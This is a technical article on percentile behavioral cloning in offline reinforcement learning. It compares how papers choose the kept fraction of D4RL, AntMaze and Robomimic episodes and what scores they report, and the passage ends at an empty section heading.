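# How much data to keep in percentile behavioral cloning: benchmark results and what sets the best fraction

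## What percentile behavioral cloning is and what it is tested on

Percentile behavioral cloning (%BC) ranks recorded episodes by total reward, keeps the top X%, and trains a policy to copy the actions in them. Researchers use it mostly as a simple baseline for more elaborate methods. The only setting it adds to ordinary behavioral cloning is the fraction of data to keep, and the best value differs between datasets.

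The method belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), the study of agents that learn to act from reward. At each step, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, nowadays a neural network, that turns states into actions. A trajectory, or episode, is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run, and its return is the sum of those rewards. A high return usually reflects good actions, but it can also be a lucky return, produced by chance in the environment or an easy starting state.

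In ordinary RL, the agent gathers its own experience by trial and error. In offline RL, it gets a fixed dataset and has to find a policy with the highest possible return without any new interaction. This suits fields such as healthcare or robotics, where trial and error is dangerous or expensive. The policy that produced the data is called the behavior policy. It is often unknown and may be a mixture, for instance of all the versions an agent went through while learning.

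### The filter and its origin

Behavioral cloning (BC) is the simplest thing to do with such a dataset: treat every recorded action as the right answer for its state and train a network to predict it. Light, Liu and Hu (2024), in *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss in a form that covers both BC and %BC:

L = Σ w · ‖π(s) − a‖

The sum runs over all recorded steps, π(s) is the action the policy proposes in state s, a is the action in the record, and w is a weight on that step. Plain BC sets w = 1 everywhere and ignores reward altogether. In %BC the weight is an indicator:

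w = 1 if G ≥ b, and w = 0 otherwise

Here G is the return of the whole episode that contains the step, and b is a threshold set so that only X% of the data passes. Training draws steps at random in small batches, so it never uses a step with zero weight. All steps in an episode get the same weight, so training keeps clumsy actions from good episodes and excludes skillful actions from bad ones.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced %BC as a diagnostic in *Decision Transformer*. Their own method, also called Decision Transformer, trains on every trajectory and is given a high target return at test time. They used %BC to test whether such a model merely finds the good trajectories in the dataset and imitates those. They ran BC on the top X% of timesteps, ordered by episode return, with X set to 10, 25, 40 and 100, and compared the scores with those of Decision Transformer. The method is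 plain BC at X = 100, and only the best trajectory is left as X falls towards zero. Between these extremes, they expected a trade-off between generalizing better by training on more data and specializing in the most desirable part of it.

They did not offer %BC as a practical algorithm, because the only way they saw to find the best X was to run each trained policy in the environment, which offline RL does not allow. Others still adopted it as a baseline, generally with X fixed in advance. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, clone the top 10% of trajectories and call this filtered BC. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, include %BC with the same 10% among the six standard algorithms they run on their library of RL datasets. The library stores each episode's summed reward so that users can select the top episodes with little computation.

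Copying only the good part of past experience predates %BC. *Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) trained an agent that was still exploring to imitate its own stored actions, but only those followed by a return higher than its current estimate of the state's value. *BAIL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) applied selection to fixed datasets by fitting an upper envelope to the returns observed from each state and cloning the 25% of state-action pairs whose returns came closest to it. Both methods compare an action's return with what was achievable from its state. %BC scores the whole episode with a single number, which is cruder but requires no value estimate.

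### The D4RL datasets

Most evidence about percentile behavioral cloning comes from D4RL, a collection of simulated tasks and datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) built for offline RL. Younis and colleagues still called it the field's default benchmark in November 2026. How its builders made each dataset determines what a filter on returns can find.

The locomotion tasks use three simulated bodies, called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The goal is to run as fast as possible without falling, within a limit of 1,000 steps per episode, as *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it. For each body there are several datasets:

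- Random: one million steps from an untrained policy.
- Medium: one million steps from a single, partly trained policy. Fu and colleagues trained it with soft actor-critic, a standard online RL algorithm, and stopped early.
- Medium-replay: everything an agent experienced while it was learning, up to the point where it reached the medium level. Early failures and late successes sit side by side.
- Medium-expert: one million steps from the medium policy and one million from a fully trained expert.

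*Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) gives the sizes and returns of several of these, together with the expert data that make up half of medium-expert:

| Dataset | Trajectories | Steps | Mean return | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,770 | 5,309 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 202 | 202,000 | 3,093 | 4,985 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,656 | 11,252 |
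| Hopper medium | 2,186 | 999,906 | 1,422 | 3,222 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 2,041 | 402,000 | 467 | 3,193 |
| Hopper expert | 1,027 | 999,494 | 3,511 | 3,759 |
| Walker2d medium | 1,190 | 999,995 | 2,852 | 4,227 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 1,093 | 302,000 | 683 | 4,132 |
| Walker2d expert | 1,000 | 999,214 | 4,921 | 5,012 |

The number of episodes and their lengths both matter for any filter. The medium-replay sets are small, and the top 10% of HalfCheetah medium-replay is about 20 episodes. Episode lengths vary because a fall ends a Hopper or Walker2d run early. Adding the Hopper rows for medium and expert shows that the expert contributes half the steps of medium-expert but only about a third of its episodes.

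The medium-replay figures are somewhat uncertain. Fu and colleagues list 200,920 steps for Hopper and 101,000 for HalfCheetah, half the table's figures, probably because the table describes a later release. *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023) counts 1,801 trajectories in Hopper medium-replay instead of 2,041. Emmons and colleagues note that the v2 release fixes faults in v0. In AntMaze, described below, the v0 faults were in the flags that mark where an episode ends. %BC needs to know where episodes end to calculate their returns, so it is worth checking the dataset version before comparing %BC scores.

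Raw returns mean little across tasks, so D4RL reports a normalized score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For locomotion, the expert is a soft actor-critic agent with returns of 12,135 on HalfCheetah, 3,234 on Hopper and 4,592 on Walker2d. Scores can exceed 100, and the Hopper expert data in the table average more than that. Chen and colleagues put the medium policy at about a third of the expert's score, but *Skill Decision Transformer* reports higher averages of 41 for HalfCheetah, 44 for Hopper and 62 for Walker2d.

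On the same scale, the gap between the mean and best episode scores varies widely across datasets. In HalfCheetah medium, the mean is 41 and the best is 45, so even a perfect filter can only select episodes slightly better than the mean. In Hopper medium-replay, the mean is 17 and the best is 99.

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, and it earns a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before. To collect the data, Fu and colleagues trained a policy to walk to nearby points and used a planner to give it waypoints through mazes of three sizes (umaze, medium and large). In the basic umaze data, the robot walks from a fixed start to a specific goal. The "diverse" sets use random starts and goals, and the "play" sets use hand-picked ones, which may not include the test goal. Each dataset has one million steps. *Skill Decision Transformer* reports that 52% of the 2,815 trajectories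 in umaze succeed, compared with 20% of the 1,204 in medium-play and 12.5% of the 1,137 in medium-diverse. Because only two returns are possible, the natural cut is between success and failure. Emmons and colleagues accordingly clone only the successful trajectories, so the dataset's success rate determines X.

AntMaze also tests stitching, which means combining good parts of different trajectories into behavior that no single trajectory shows. If one trajectory leads from A to B and another from B to C, a learner that can stitch learns to go from A to C.

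Franka Kitchen poses the same problem for a robot arm, with human demonstrations as data. The arm has to complete four subtasks, such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle. The return reflects how many it finishes, so a normalized score of 50 corresponds to about two subtasks. The "complete" dataset has only 3,680 steps, and every trajectory in it performs all the subtasks in order. "Partial" and "mixed" have 136,950 steps each. Some trajectories in partial solve the whole task, and Fu and colleagues remarked that an imitation learner could succeed there by choosing the right subset. That is close to a description of %BC, which got its name a year later. No trajectory in mixed solves the whole task, so a learner has to stitch parts of different trajectories together. Younis and colleagues swap the descriptions of partial and mixed, so scores under either label should be checked.

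Their library also includes a version of D4RL fully regenerated on maintained simulation software, and the new data differ from the old. On the play data for the large maze, plain BC scores 20.0 in their runs and 0.0 in those of Emmons and colleagues. Younis and colleagues report the best checkpoint during training, which may partly explain the gap. The reference experts in their separate locomotion collection are also stronger (1.49 times D4RL's on Walker2d), so a score of 100 there represents a higher return.

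Fu and colleagues list randomness in the environment among the properties that D4RL does not explore in depth, and its locomotion simulators are deterministic. Good results for %BC on these tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well it works where high returns are often due to luck.

Two other data sources are Atari video games and Robomimic. For Atari, Chen and colleagues used 500,000 of the 50 million transitions that a DQN agent, an early deep RL system, observed while learning to play. Robomimic, which Mandlekar and colleagues released in 2021, is a benchmark for learning robot manipulation from demonstrations, many of them by people of varying skill.

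### What other methods do with the low-return data

%BC discards most of a dataset, whereas its main competitors use all of it and differ in how they keep the bad trajectories from making the policy worse.

A return-conditioned policy keeps all the trajectories and labels them with their returns. Decision Transformer uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and learns to predict each action from the recent sequence of states, actions and returns-to-go, where a return-to-go is the sum of the rewards still to come. A poor trajectory therefore shows it how to act when the requested return is low. At test time the user requests a high return, and the program reduces that number as rewards arrive. Chen and colleagues argue that the trajectories that filtering would remove improve generalization, even if they are very different from the behavior the user wants.

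RvS-R, the reward-conditioned method of Emmons and colleagues, does the same with a much simpler model. An ordinary network with two hidden layers takes only the current state and the average reward per step over the rest of the episode. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded action given both inputs. The user still has to choose what return to request. Emmons and colleagues tuned this target for every task, and it is about as awkward to choose offline as X.

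Value-based offline RL instead estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, from the rule that this value should equal the immediate reward plus the (slightly discounted) value of what follows. Under this rule, a failed trajectory is still informative because it records which state each action led to. If it passes through a state from which another trajectory went on to succeed, the high value of that state raises the estimated value of the action that led there. This is how value-based methods can stitch. However, no data corrects the estimates for actions missing from the dataset, so a policy trained to maximize value will drift towards the actions whose values are overestimated.

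*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Kang, Ma et al., 2023) describes three common remedies, including Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) and TD3+BC. CQL changes the value estimate by adding a penalty, log Σ exp Q(s, a) over possible actions minus the average Q of the recorded ones, which pushes values down for actions outside the data and up for those inside. TD3+BC constrains the policy by adding a BC term to TD3, a standard online algorithm, to keep the chosen actions close to the recorded ones.

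Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) learns values without evaluating unrecorded actions. It fits a state value V(s) with a lopsided squared error, |τ − 1(x < 0)| · x², where x = Q(s, a) − V(s) and 1(x < 0) equals 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ above one half, the error is larger when V is too low than when it is too high, so V moves towards the value of the best recorded action in that state. IQL then trains its policy by cloning the data with a weight that grows exponentially with Q(s, a) − V(s). This is again weighted BC, but each action gets its own graded weight instead of the 0 or 1 that %BC gives a whole episode, so a good action in a failed episode can still get a large weight.

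## Ranking the episodes and making the cut

Two groups can both report "10%BC" on the same dataset and still have trained on very different data, because papers differ in how they count the top 10%, how they handle ties and which score they use. They also differ in how long they train.

### Timesteps or trajectories

Chen and colleagues take episodes from the top of the ranked list until those episodes contain X% of all recorded timesteps. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, credit the method to Chen and colleagues but describe it as keeping the top fraction ρ of trajectories, whatever their length. Emmons and colleagues also count trajectories rather than timesteps.

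The two cuts agree when all episodes are equally long, as in HalfCheetah. In Hopper, most bad episodes end early in a fall. Suppose a Hopper dataset has 1,000 episodes, of which 900 end in a fall after 150 steps and 100 reach the 1,000-step limit. The dataset then has 235,000 steps.

| Cut | Episodes kept | Steps kept | Share of episodes | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of timesteps | 23 | 23,000 | 2.3% | 9.8% |
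| Top 10% of trajectories | 100 | 100,000 | 10% | 42.6% |

Real datasets can come close to this. Episodes in Hopper medium-replay average only 197 steps. The top 10% of trajectories is 204 episodes, which would hold half the dataset if they all reached the step limit. The top 10% of timesteps would be only 40 full-length episodes.

Whether the cut is measured in timesteps or trajectories can also change which policies the data comes from. In Hopper medium-expert, half the timesteps but only 1,027 of the 3,213 trajectories come from the expert. If every expert trajectory outranks every medium one, the top 40% of timesteps is all expert data, but the top 40% of trajectories includes 258 from the medium policy out of 1,285.

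When success ends the episode, good episodes are shorter and the bias reverses. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people steer a robot arm for *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, the paper behind Robomimic. In the Can task, where the arm moves a can into a bin, the two best operators contributed 100 of the 300 demonstrations. Their demonstrations averaged 143 steps, compared with 209 across all 300, so they make up a third of the demonstrations but only 23% of the steps.

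The top X% of the data can be counted in timesteps, which fixes the amount of training data, or in trajectories, which fixes how selective the filter is. Either unit is valid, but a value of X found with one does not carry over to the other.

### Ties and success filters

Percentile cuts rely on differences in score, but AntMaze episodes have only two possible scores. In medium-play, a top-10% cut has to pick 120 of about 240 successes. These all have the same score, so which ones are kept depends on the sorting routine and the order of the file.

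A cut wider than the success rate causes a different problem. At X = 25 on AntMaze medium-diverse, code that takes the top 25% of a sorted list runs out of successes halfway and fills the rest with arbitrary failures. The problem is worse in code that computes a threshold b and keeps every episode with a return of at least b. There, b is 0, so every episode passes and the supposed 25%BC is plain BC.

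Emmons and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping every successful trajectory in AntMaze. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, do the same with Robomimic's machine-generated data for Can and Lift, a task where the arm has to raise a cube. They list 244 of 1,500 trajectories for Lift and 716 of 3,900 for Can, but don't say what the smaller numbers count.

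These are almost certainly counts of successes. Mandlekar and colleagues saved copies of an RL agent at intervals during training and recorded 300 runs from each. The robomimic documentation lists 5 copies for Lift and 13 for Can, which matches the totals. Most copies never succeeded, and the last few succeeded about 70–80% of the time. One copy at 81% would yield 244 successes, and three at 80% would yield about 716.

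Expressed as a kept fraction, a success filter can mean anything from about 3% to 100%:

| Dataset | Successful trajectories | Implied X |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze umaze | 52% of 2,815 | 52% |
| AntMaze medium-play | 20% of 1,204 | 20% |
| AntMaze medium-diverse | 12.5% of 1,137 | 12.5% |
| Robomimic Lift, machine-generated | 244 of 1,500 | 16.3% |
| Robomimic Can, machine-generated | 716 of 3,900 | 18.4% |
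| Robomimic Can-Paired | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Robomimic, human demonstrations | all | 100% |
| Key-to-Door, random actions | about 31 of 1,000 | about 3% |

In Can-Paired, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions, so keeping only successes removes exactly half the episodes. The other human demonstrations all succeed, so the same filter removes none of them. Key-to-Door is a grid world in which the agent must pick up a key early on to get a reward at a door later. Chen and colleagues trained only on its successful episodes and called the method %BC, so the original paper uses that name for two different filters.

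Robomimic's raw files may contain no tied returns. Mandlekar and colleagues define the reward as 1 whenever a step leads to a solved state, and the machine-generated runs continue to 150 steps whether or not the task is solved. Unless the loading code ends an episode at its first success, the sum of rewards counts the steps spent in a solved state, so quick successes rank first. Omori and colleagues instead define the reward as 1 on the last step of a successful trajectory and 0 otherwise, which gives all successes the same return.

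Some successes are flukes, and a stricter filter can remove many of them. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026), which trains a robot hand to grasp objects, keeps a trajectory only if the policy that produced it also succeeds in five more runs from varied starting conditions. If the runs are independent, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time passes this test about a third of the time, and one that succeeds half the time passes about 3% of the time. The test needs new runs, so it can be used during data collection but not by someone who has only the finished dataset.

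### Which score to rank by

The usual score is the plain sum of rewards, which is also what D4RL's normalized score measures. Value-based methods usually discount, meaning that they multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for TD3+BC and IQL but rank episodes for %BC by the undiscounted sum. The choice can reverse a ranking, as two invented episodes show:

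| Episode | Total return | Discounted return (γ = 0.99) | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks steadily: reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Sprints and falls: reward of 3 per step for 100 steps | 300 | 190 | 3 |

Only total return ranks the steady walker first. Emmons and colleagues faced the same issue when computing the average reward that RvS-R takes as input. They found it important to divide by the maximum episode length, which treats an agent that falls as earning zero reward for the remaining steps. With that divisor, average reward ranks whole episodes exactly as total return does.

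Discounting distorts the ranking most when the reward arrives at the end. Omori and colleagues also test on a version of D4RL that moves each episode's whole return to its last step. For this version, they keep the top 10% of trajectories by final return. Moving the reward doesn't change undiscounted totals, but with γ = 0.99, a return of 3,000 received at step 1,000 shrinks to 0.13, while a return of 200 received at step 100 shrinks only to 74. A discounted ranking would therefore put an episode that ended in an early fall far ahead of one that ran to the end.

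When every human demonstration succeeds, length is often a better guide to quality than total return, which cannot separate good demonstrations from bad. *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) treats shorter Robomimic demonstrations as better because the reward is fixed and comes at the end. In the Can task, demonstrations average 143 steps for the better operators, 181 for the middling ones and 304 for the worse ones. Averaged over three tasks, BC succeeded 80% of the time when trained on the better operators' data and 60% when trained on the worse operators'.

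That comparison groups the data by operator, but length is a noisier guide to the quality of a single demonstration. In the Can task, the lengths of the worse operators' demonstrations have a standard deviation of 148 steps, so some are as short as a typical one from the better operators.

*IRIS* (2019) did filter by length, keeping the fastest 225 of more than 1,100 crowdsourced demonstrations of a can-moving task, or about 20%.

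The right ranking rule depends on the task. In Hopper, a short episode usually means a fall, so ranking the shortest first would select the failures. In HalfCheetah and in Robomimic's machine-generated data, all episodes have the same length, so length can't be used to rank them. Where success matters most but speed also matters, a sensible compromise is to keep the successes and use length to break ties.

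### Training on the smaller dataset

After the cut, training is ordinary BC, but settings that suit the full dataset may not suit a tenth of it. The main papers used these:

| Study | Network | Batch size | Learning rate | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, locomotion | 3 layers, width 256 | 64 | 0.0001 | 25,000 gradient steps |
| Chen and colleagues, Atari | 6-layer transformer, width 128 | 128 (Pong: 512) | 0.0006 | at most 5 epochs |
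| Brandfonbrener and colleagues | 2 layers, width 256 | 256 | 0.001 | 500,000 gradient steps |
| Omori and colleagues | 2 layers, width 512 | 100 | 0.0001 | 100 epochs |

A gradient step is one update of the network from one batch, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. When X varies, it matters which of the two a study holds fixed. In the locomotion experiments, Chen and colleagues used 25,000 gradient steps for every X. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, that is about 8 epochs on the full dataset but 79 on the top 10%. On Atari they fixed epochs instead, so the top 10% got about a tenth as many gradient steps as the full data (about 2,000 instead of 20,000 for most games). Too little training could therefore explain part of 10%BC's weakness on Atari.

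In Chen and colleagues' locomotion recipe, the learning rate also rises linearly over the first 100,000 steps, but training stops at 25,000. If the settings are exactly as listed, the rate never exceeds a quarter of its nominal value. This may have lowered the score of plain BC, which was 4.3 on HalfCheetah medium-replay in their runs and 36.6 in those of Emmons and colleagues. However, Chen and colleagues found that training longer did not help, which is evidence against this explanation.

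At the other extreme, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried ρ = 0.02, which leaves about four episodes of HalfCheetah medium-replay. They trained for 500,000 steps, or roughly 32,000 passes through those episodes, which is enough for a network to memorize them.

A smaller network or more regularization can reduce overfitting, but how much to apply depends on the data. Emmons and colleagues suggest widening the network until performance stops improving and then trying a little dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units (10% in their case) during training. For RvS, dropout usually helped on Kitchen's small "complete" dataset and hurt on the large Hopper medium-expert set. It also hurt on AntMaze medium-play, which surprised the researchers because so few trajectories there succeed. Mandlekar and colleagues found that enlarging one part of their BC network lowered success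 on every human dataset they tried.

Held-out data helps less than one would expect. Brandfonbrener and colleagues set aside 10% of the trajectories for validation. Splitting by whole trajectories is right, since neighboring steps are nearly identical. But in Kitchen, Emmons and colleagues saw returns differ by a factor of up to 1.4 between settings with almost the same validation loss. Mandlekar and colleagues compared ways of choosing among the policies saved during a run. Taking the one with the lowest validation loss, or the last one, gave results 10% to 100% worse than the best saved policy.

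A fixed number of gradient steps is the safer default for comparing several values of X, because fixed epochs give the smallest datasets the least training. The largest dataset may still get too few steps and the smallest too many, so both are worth checking.

### The procedure in pseudocode

The version below accepts either unit and keeps whole episodes only. It always keeps at least one episode, even if that exceeds the budget.

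```
input: episodes, kept fraction X (from 0 to 1),
       unit ("timesteps" or "trajectories"), number of gradient steps

set aside 10% of the episodes for validation

if the reward only marks success or failure:
    kept = all successful episodes            # X is now the success rate
else:
    for each episode: score = undiscounted sum of its rewards
    shuffle with a fixed seed, then sort by score, highest first
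    if unit is "timesteps":    budget = X * total number of timesteps
    if unit is "trajectories": budget = X * number of episodes
    kept = empty list; used = 0
    for each episode in sorted order:
        cost = its length if unit is "timesteps", otherwise 1
        if kept is not empty and used + cost > budget: stop
        add the episode to kept; used = used + cost

print the number of episodes and timesteps in kept, and the lowest score

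repeat for the chosen number of gradient steps:
    draw a random batch of (state s, action a) pairs from kept
    update the policy π to reduce the average of ‖π(s) − a‖²
```

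## What happens to the score as the kept fraction changes

In the D4RL sweep that introduced %BC, keeping the smallest fraction of the data gave the best average score, and most differences between fractions were small enough to be due to chance. D4RL therefore gives little support to the common summary that a moderate percentile works best.

### The original sweep

Chen and colleagues ran that sweep in 2021 on eight datasets, six of them from D4RL. The other two are for Reacher, a simulated two-dimensional arm that has to reach a goal. They generated the Reacher data themselves, following D4RL's method. These are the normalized scores:

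| Dataset | 10%BC | 25%BC | 40%BC | 100%BC | Best X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.9 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 40 and 100 |
| Hopper medium | 65.9 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 63.9 | 10 |
| Walker2d medium | 78.8 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 77.3 | 25 |
| Reacher medium | 51.0 | 48.9 | 58.2 | 58.4 | 100 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 40.8 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 40 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 70.6 | 58.6 | 31.0 | 27.6 | 10 |
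| Walker2d medium-replay | 70.4 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 36.9 | 10 |
| Reacher medium-replay | 33.1 | 16.2 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 10 |
| Average | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 | 10 |

The average score falls steadily as the kept fraction rises. Keeping 10% gives the best score on four datasets. Keeping 25% is best only on Walker2d medium, by 2.1 points, and keeping 40% is best without a tie only on HalfCheetah medium-replay, by 0.2 points.

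The whole decline comes from the medium-replay data, where the average over the four tasks falls from 53.7 at 10% to 45.9, 37.5 and then 18.6 as X increases. On the medium data, the average stays between 59 and 62 at every X. A single policy produced each medium dataset, so good and bad episodes show much the same behavior, and it matters little which ones the filter keeps. Training on less data also does little harm. According to *Offline Behavioral Data Selection* (2025), BC trained on random subsets of relabeled D4RL data stops improving long before the subset reaches the size of the full dataset.

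Because 10% was the smallest fraction tested, the results can't show whether a stricter filter would do better. As the kept fraction fell from 25% to 10%, the score was still rising steeply on two of the medium-replay datasets, from 58.6 to 70.6 on Hopper and from 16.2 to 33.1 on Reacher. The peak could be at 5% or 2%. At some point, though, a stricter filter must leave too little data, since the top 1% of Hopper medium-replay is only about four full-length episodes.

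Choosing the best of the four values of X for each dataset raises the average score to 57.9, only 1.2 points above a fixed 10%. Reacher medium accounts for about three quarters of that gain, and the average gain on the six D4RL datasets is 0.4 points. These figures are probably too high for this grid, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favors lucky runs. A grid with finer steps or lower values could still reveal a larger gain. The gap is larger for poorer fixed choices. A fixed 25% averages 5.2 points below the best X for each dataset, a fixed 40% is 8.5 below, and plain BC is 18.4 below.

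### Which differences exceed the noise

Chen and colleagues ran Decision Transformer with three random seeds and reported the spread of its scores, but they gave no error bars for %BC on these datasets. Bhargava and colleagues trained plain BC on the same D4RL datasets with five seeds and reported standard deviations, which give a rough idea of the noise. If scores have standard deviation s across seeds, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of s · √(2/3), or about 0.8s. The threshold in the next table is twice this standard error. It assumes that %BC also had three seeds and varies between seeds as much as plain BC does.

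| Dataset | Threshold | 10% minus 25% | 10% minus 40% | 10% minus 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Hopper medium | 9.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Walker2d medium | 19.7 | −2.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 15.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 36.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 17.6 | 12.0 | 39.6 | 43.0 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 8.1 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 33.5 |

Only four of the 18 differences exceed the threshold, all on medium-replay data: 10%BC beats plain BC for all three bodies and 40%BC on Hopper. No difference between 10%BC and 25%BC exceeds it. The closest is 10%BC's 12-point lead on Hopper medium-replay, which may be real, because policies trained on the more uniform filtered data may vary less between seeds. With Decision Transformer's spread on that dataset, 7.0, the threshold would be 11.4 and the lead would just exceed it.

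Bhargava and colleagues did not run Reacher, so differences there can be judged only against the spread reported in Decision Transformer. By that measure, keeping 10% of the data clearly scores best on Reacher medium-replay. On Reacher medium, 10% trails 40% and 100% by about 7 points, which exceeds the threshold of 5.6. This is the only dataset in the sweep where 10% looks too strict.

### A later sweep with a peak at 20–40%

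In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues also varied X, using the medium-replay and medium-expert data for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They trained BC on the X% of trajectories with the highest returns and averaged the scores over the three environments. BC did best with 20–40% of the data. With all of it, BC averaged only 14.6 on medium-replay and 47.7 on medium-expert.

In the same test, CQL reached its best score with about 5% of the data, and on medium-replay its score fell as the fraction rose from 20% to 80%. Decision Transformer needed about 20% to reach its best score but never got worse with more. Low-return data can therefore hurt a value-based method too, though it hurt BC far more.

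The peak at 20–40% differs from Chen and colleagues' 2021 sweep, in which 10% had the best average, partly because that sweep has no medium-expert data. Experts produced 50% of the trajectories in HalfCheetah medium-expert, 46% in Walker2d and 32% in Hopper. If the expert's episodes rank above the medium policy's, the top 20% or 30% of trajectories contain only expert data and larger fractions start to include the medium policy's, so a peak in that region would be expected.

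It is less clear why keeping a smaller fraction of expert data would lower the score. Emmons and colleagues averaged 104.3 on the medium-expert datasets with the top 10% of trajectories. That is already slightly above expert level, so a different fraction has little room to improve the score on those datasets.

A difference in units doesn't explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues measured the kept fraction in timesteps. Bhargava and colleagues describe their subsets as the best X% of the data, which could mean trajectories or timesteps. If they counted trajectories, the peak on Hopper and Walker2d would be even further from 10% when measured in timesteps, and the disagreement would be larger.

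Training length is a more promising explanation. Bhargava and colleagues list 50,000 gradient steps with batches of 512, or 16 times as many training samples as Chen and colleagues used. On the top 10% of HalfCheetah medium-replay, that is nearly 1,270 passes through the data instead of 79. If the network starts to memorize the few remaining episodes, scores at small X fall and the peak moves to a larger X. Neither group varied training length and X together to test this.

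The contradiction is also smaller than it looks. On medium-replay, Chen and colleagues' scores for the same three bodies average 60.6 at 10%, 55.8 at 25% and 46.4 at 40%. Hopper accounts for nearly all of that decline, and its drop between 10% and 25% is within the noise. BC scores much lower in both sweeps when it trains on all the data, but neither sweep reliably ranks 10% against 25%.

### How the gain depends on plain BC

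The improvement a paper reports from filtering depends heavily on how well its plain BC works. In the clearest case, HalfCheetah medium-replay, Chen and colleagues and Emmons and colleagues both report a 10%BC score of about 41. Their plain BC scores are 4.3 and 36.6, so filtering adds 36.5 points in the first paper and 4.0 in the second.

In 2023, Kang and colleagues also compared plain BC with 10%BC, keeping X fixed. The next table gives the scores before and after filtering, with the plain BC scores of Bhargava and colleagues for comparison.

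| Dataset | Chen and colleagues | Emmons and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Bhargava and colleagues, plain BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 43.1 → 42.9 | 42.6 → 42.5 | 42.6 → 41.6 | 42.8 |
| Hopper medium | 63.9 → 65.9 | 52.9 → 56.9 | 56.8 → 56.2 | 64.4 |
| Walker2d medium | 77.3 → 78.8 | 75.3 → 75.0 | 69.5 → 71.4 | 54.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 4.3 → 40.8 | 36.6 → 40.6 | 36.6 → 37.1 | 9.8 |
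| Hopper medium-replay | 27.6 → 70.6 | 18.1 → 75.9 | 45.1 → 70.0 | 16.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 36.9 → 70.4 | 26.0 → 62.5 | 23.3 → 54.4 | 17.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 59.9 → not run | 55.2 → 92.9 | 47.0 → 86.4 | 43.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 79.6 → 102.6 | 52.5 → 110.9 | 55.4 → 102.1 | 62.2 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 36.6 → not run | 107.5 → 109.0 | 93.3 → 108.7 | 38.0 |

Chen and colleagues' score of 102.6 for Hopper medium-expert comes from a separate experiment on delayed rewards, where they don't state what percentage of the data they kept. It was probably 10%, because the other %BC scores in that experiment match their 10% column.

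Scores for filtered BC mostly agree across papers, but scores for plain BC vary widely. On Walker2d medium-expert, plain BC ranges from 36.6 to 107.5, while both groups that filtered the data got about 109. Emmons and colleagues gained 1.5 points from filtering, but the same filtered score would be 72 points above Chen and colleagues' baseline.

In the HalfCheetah medium-replay dataset, the average episode has a normalized score of about 27 and the best about 42. A policy that scores 4.3 does far worse than the behavior it copies, which suggests a problem in training and makes that baseline harder to believe. The 10%BC policy scores 41, nearly matching the best recorded episode, so there was little left to gain from tuning X.

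Chen and colleagues' low plain BC score probably comes from their code or its settings. Bhargava and colleagues used the public version of that code as their reference implementation, and they also got a low plain BC score on this dataset. Their average was 9.8 with a standard deviation of 9.2, so some seeds must have done much better than others. Network size is an unlikely cause, because Kang and colleagues reached 36.6 with only two hidden layers of 256 units. If Chen and colleagues' plain BC had scored 36.6, its average over the eight datasets would have been 4 points higher, and 10%BC would have led by 13 points instead of 17.

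Even with better baselines, filtering helps a lot on some data. On Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay, it adds at least 24.9 points in all three papers. Averaged over the three medium-replay datasets, the gain is 37.7 points in Chen et al., 32.8 in Emmons et al. and 18.8 in Kang et al. On the medium data, the gain is about 1 point or less in every paper.

The measured gain from filtering also depends on how a paper picks its final score. Kang and colleagues' main figures average the last several evaluations during training, but they also report the best evaluation, which a user without access to the environment could not identify. On Hopper medium-replay, the gain is 24.9 points by the first measure and 11.7 by the second, because plain BC's score fluctuates during training and the best evaluation is taken at a high point. Kang and colleagues used three seeds and 100 test episodes per evaluation.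 Neither they nor Emmons and colleagues give error bars for these columns, so a difference as small as the 0.5 points on HalfCheetah medium-replay is not evidence of a real effect.

### Fractions below 10%

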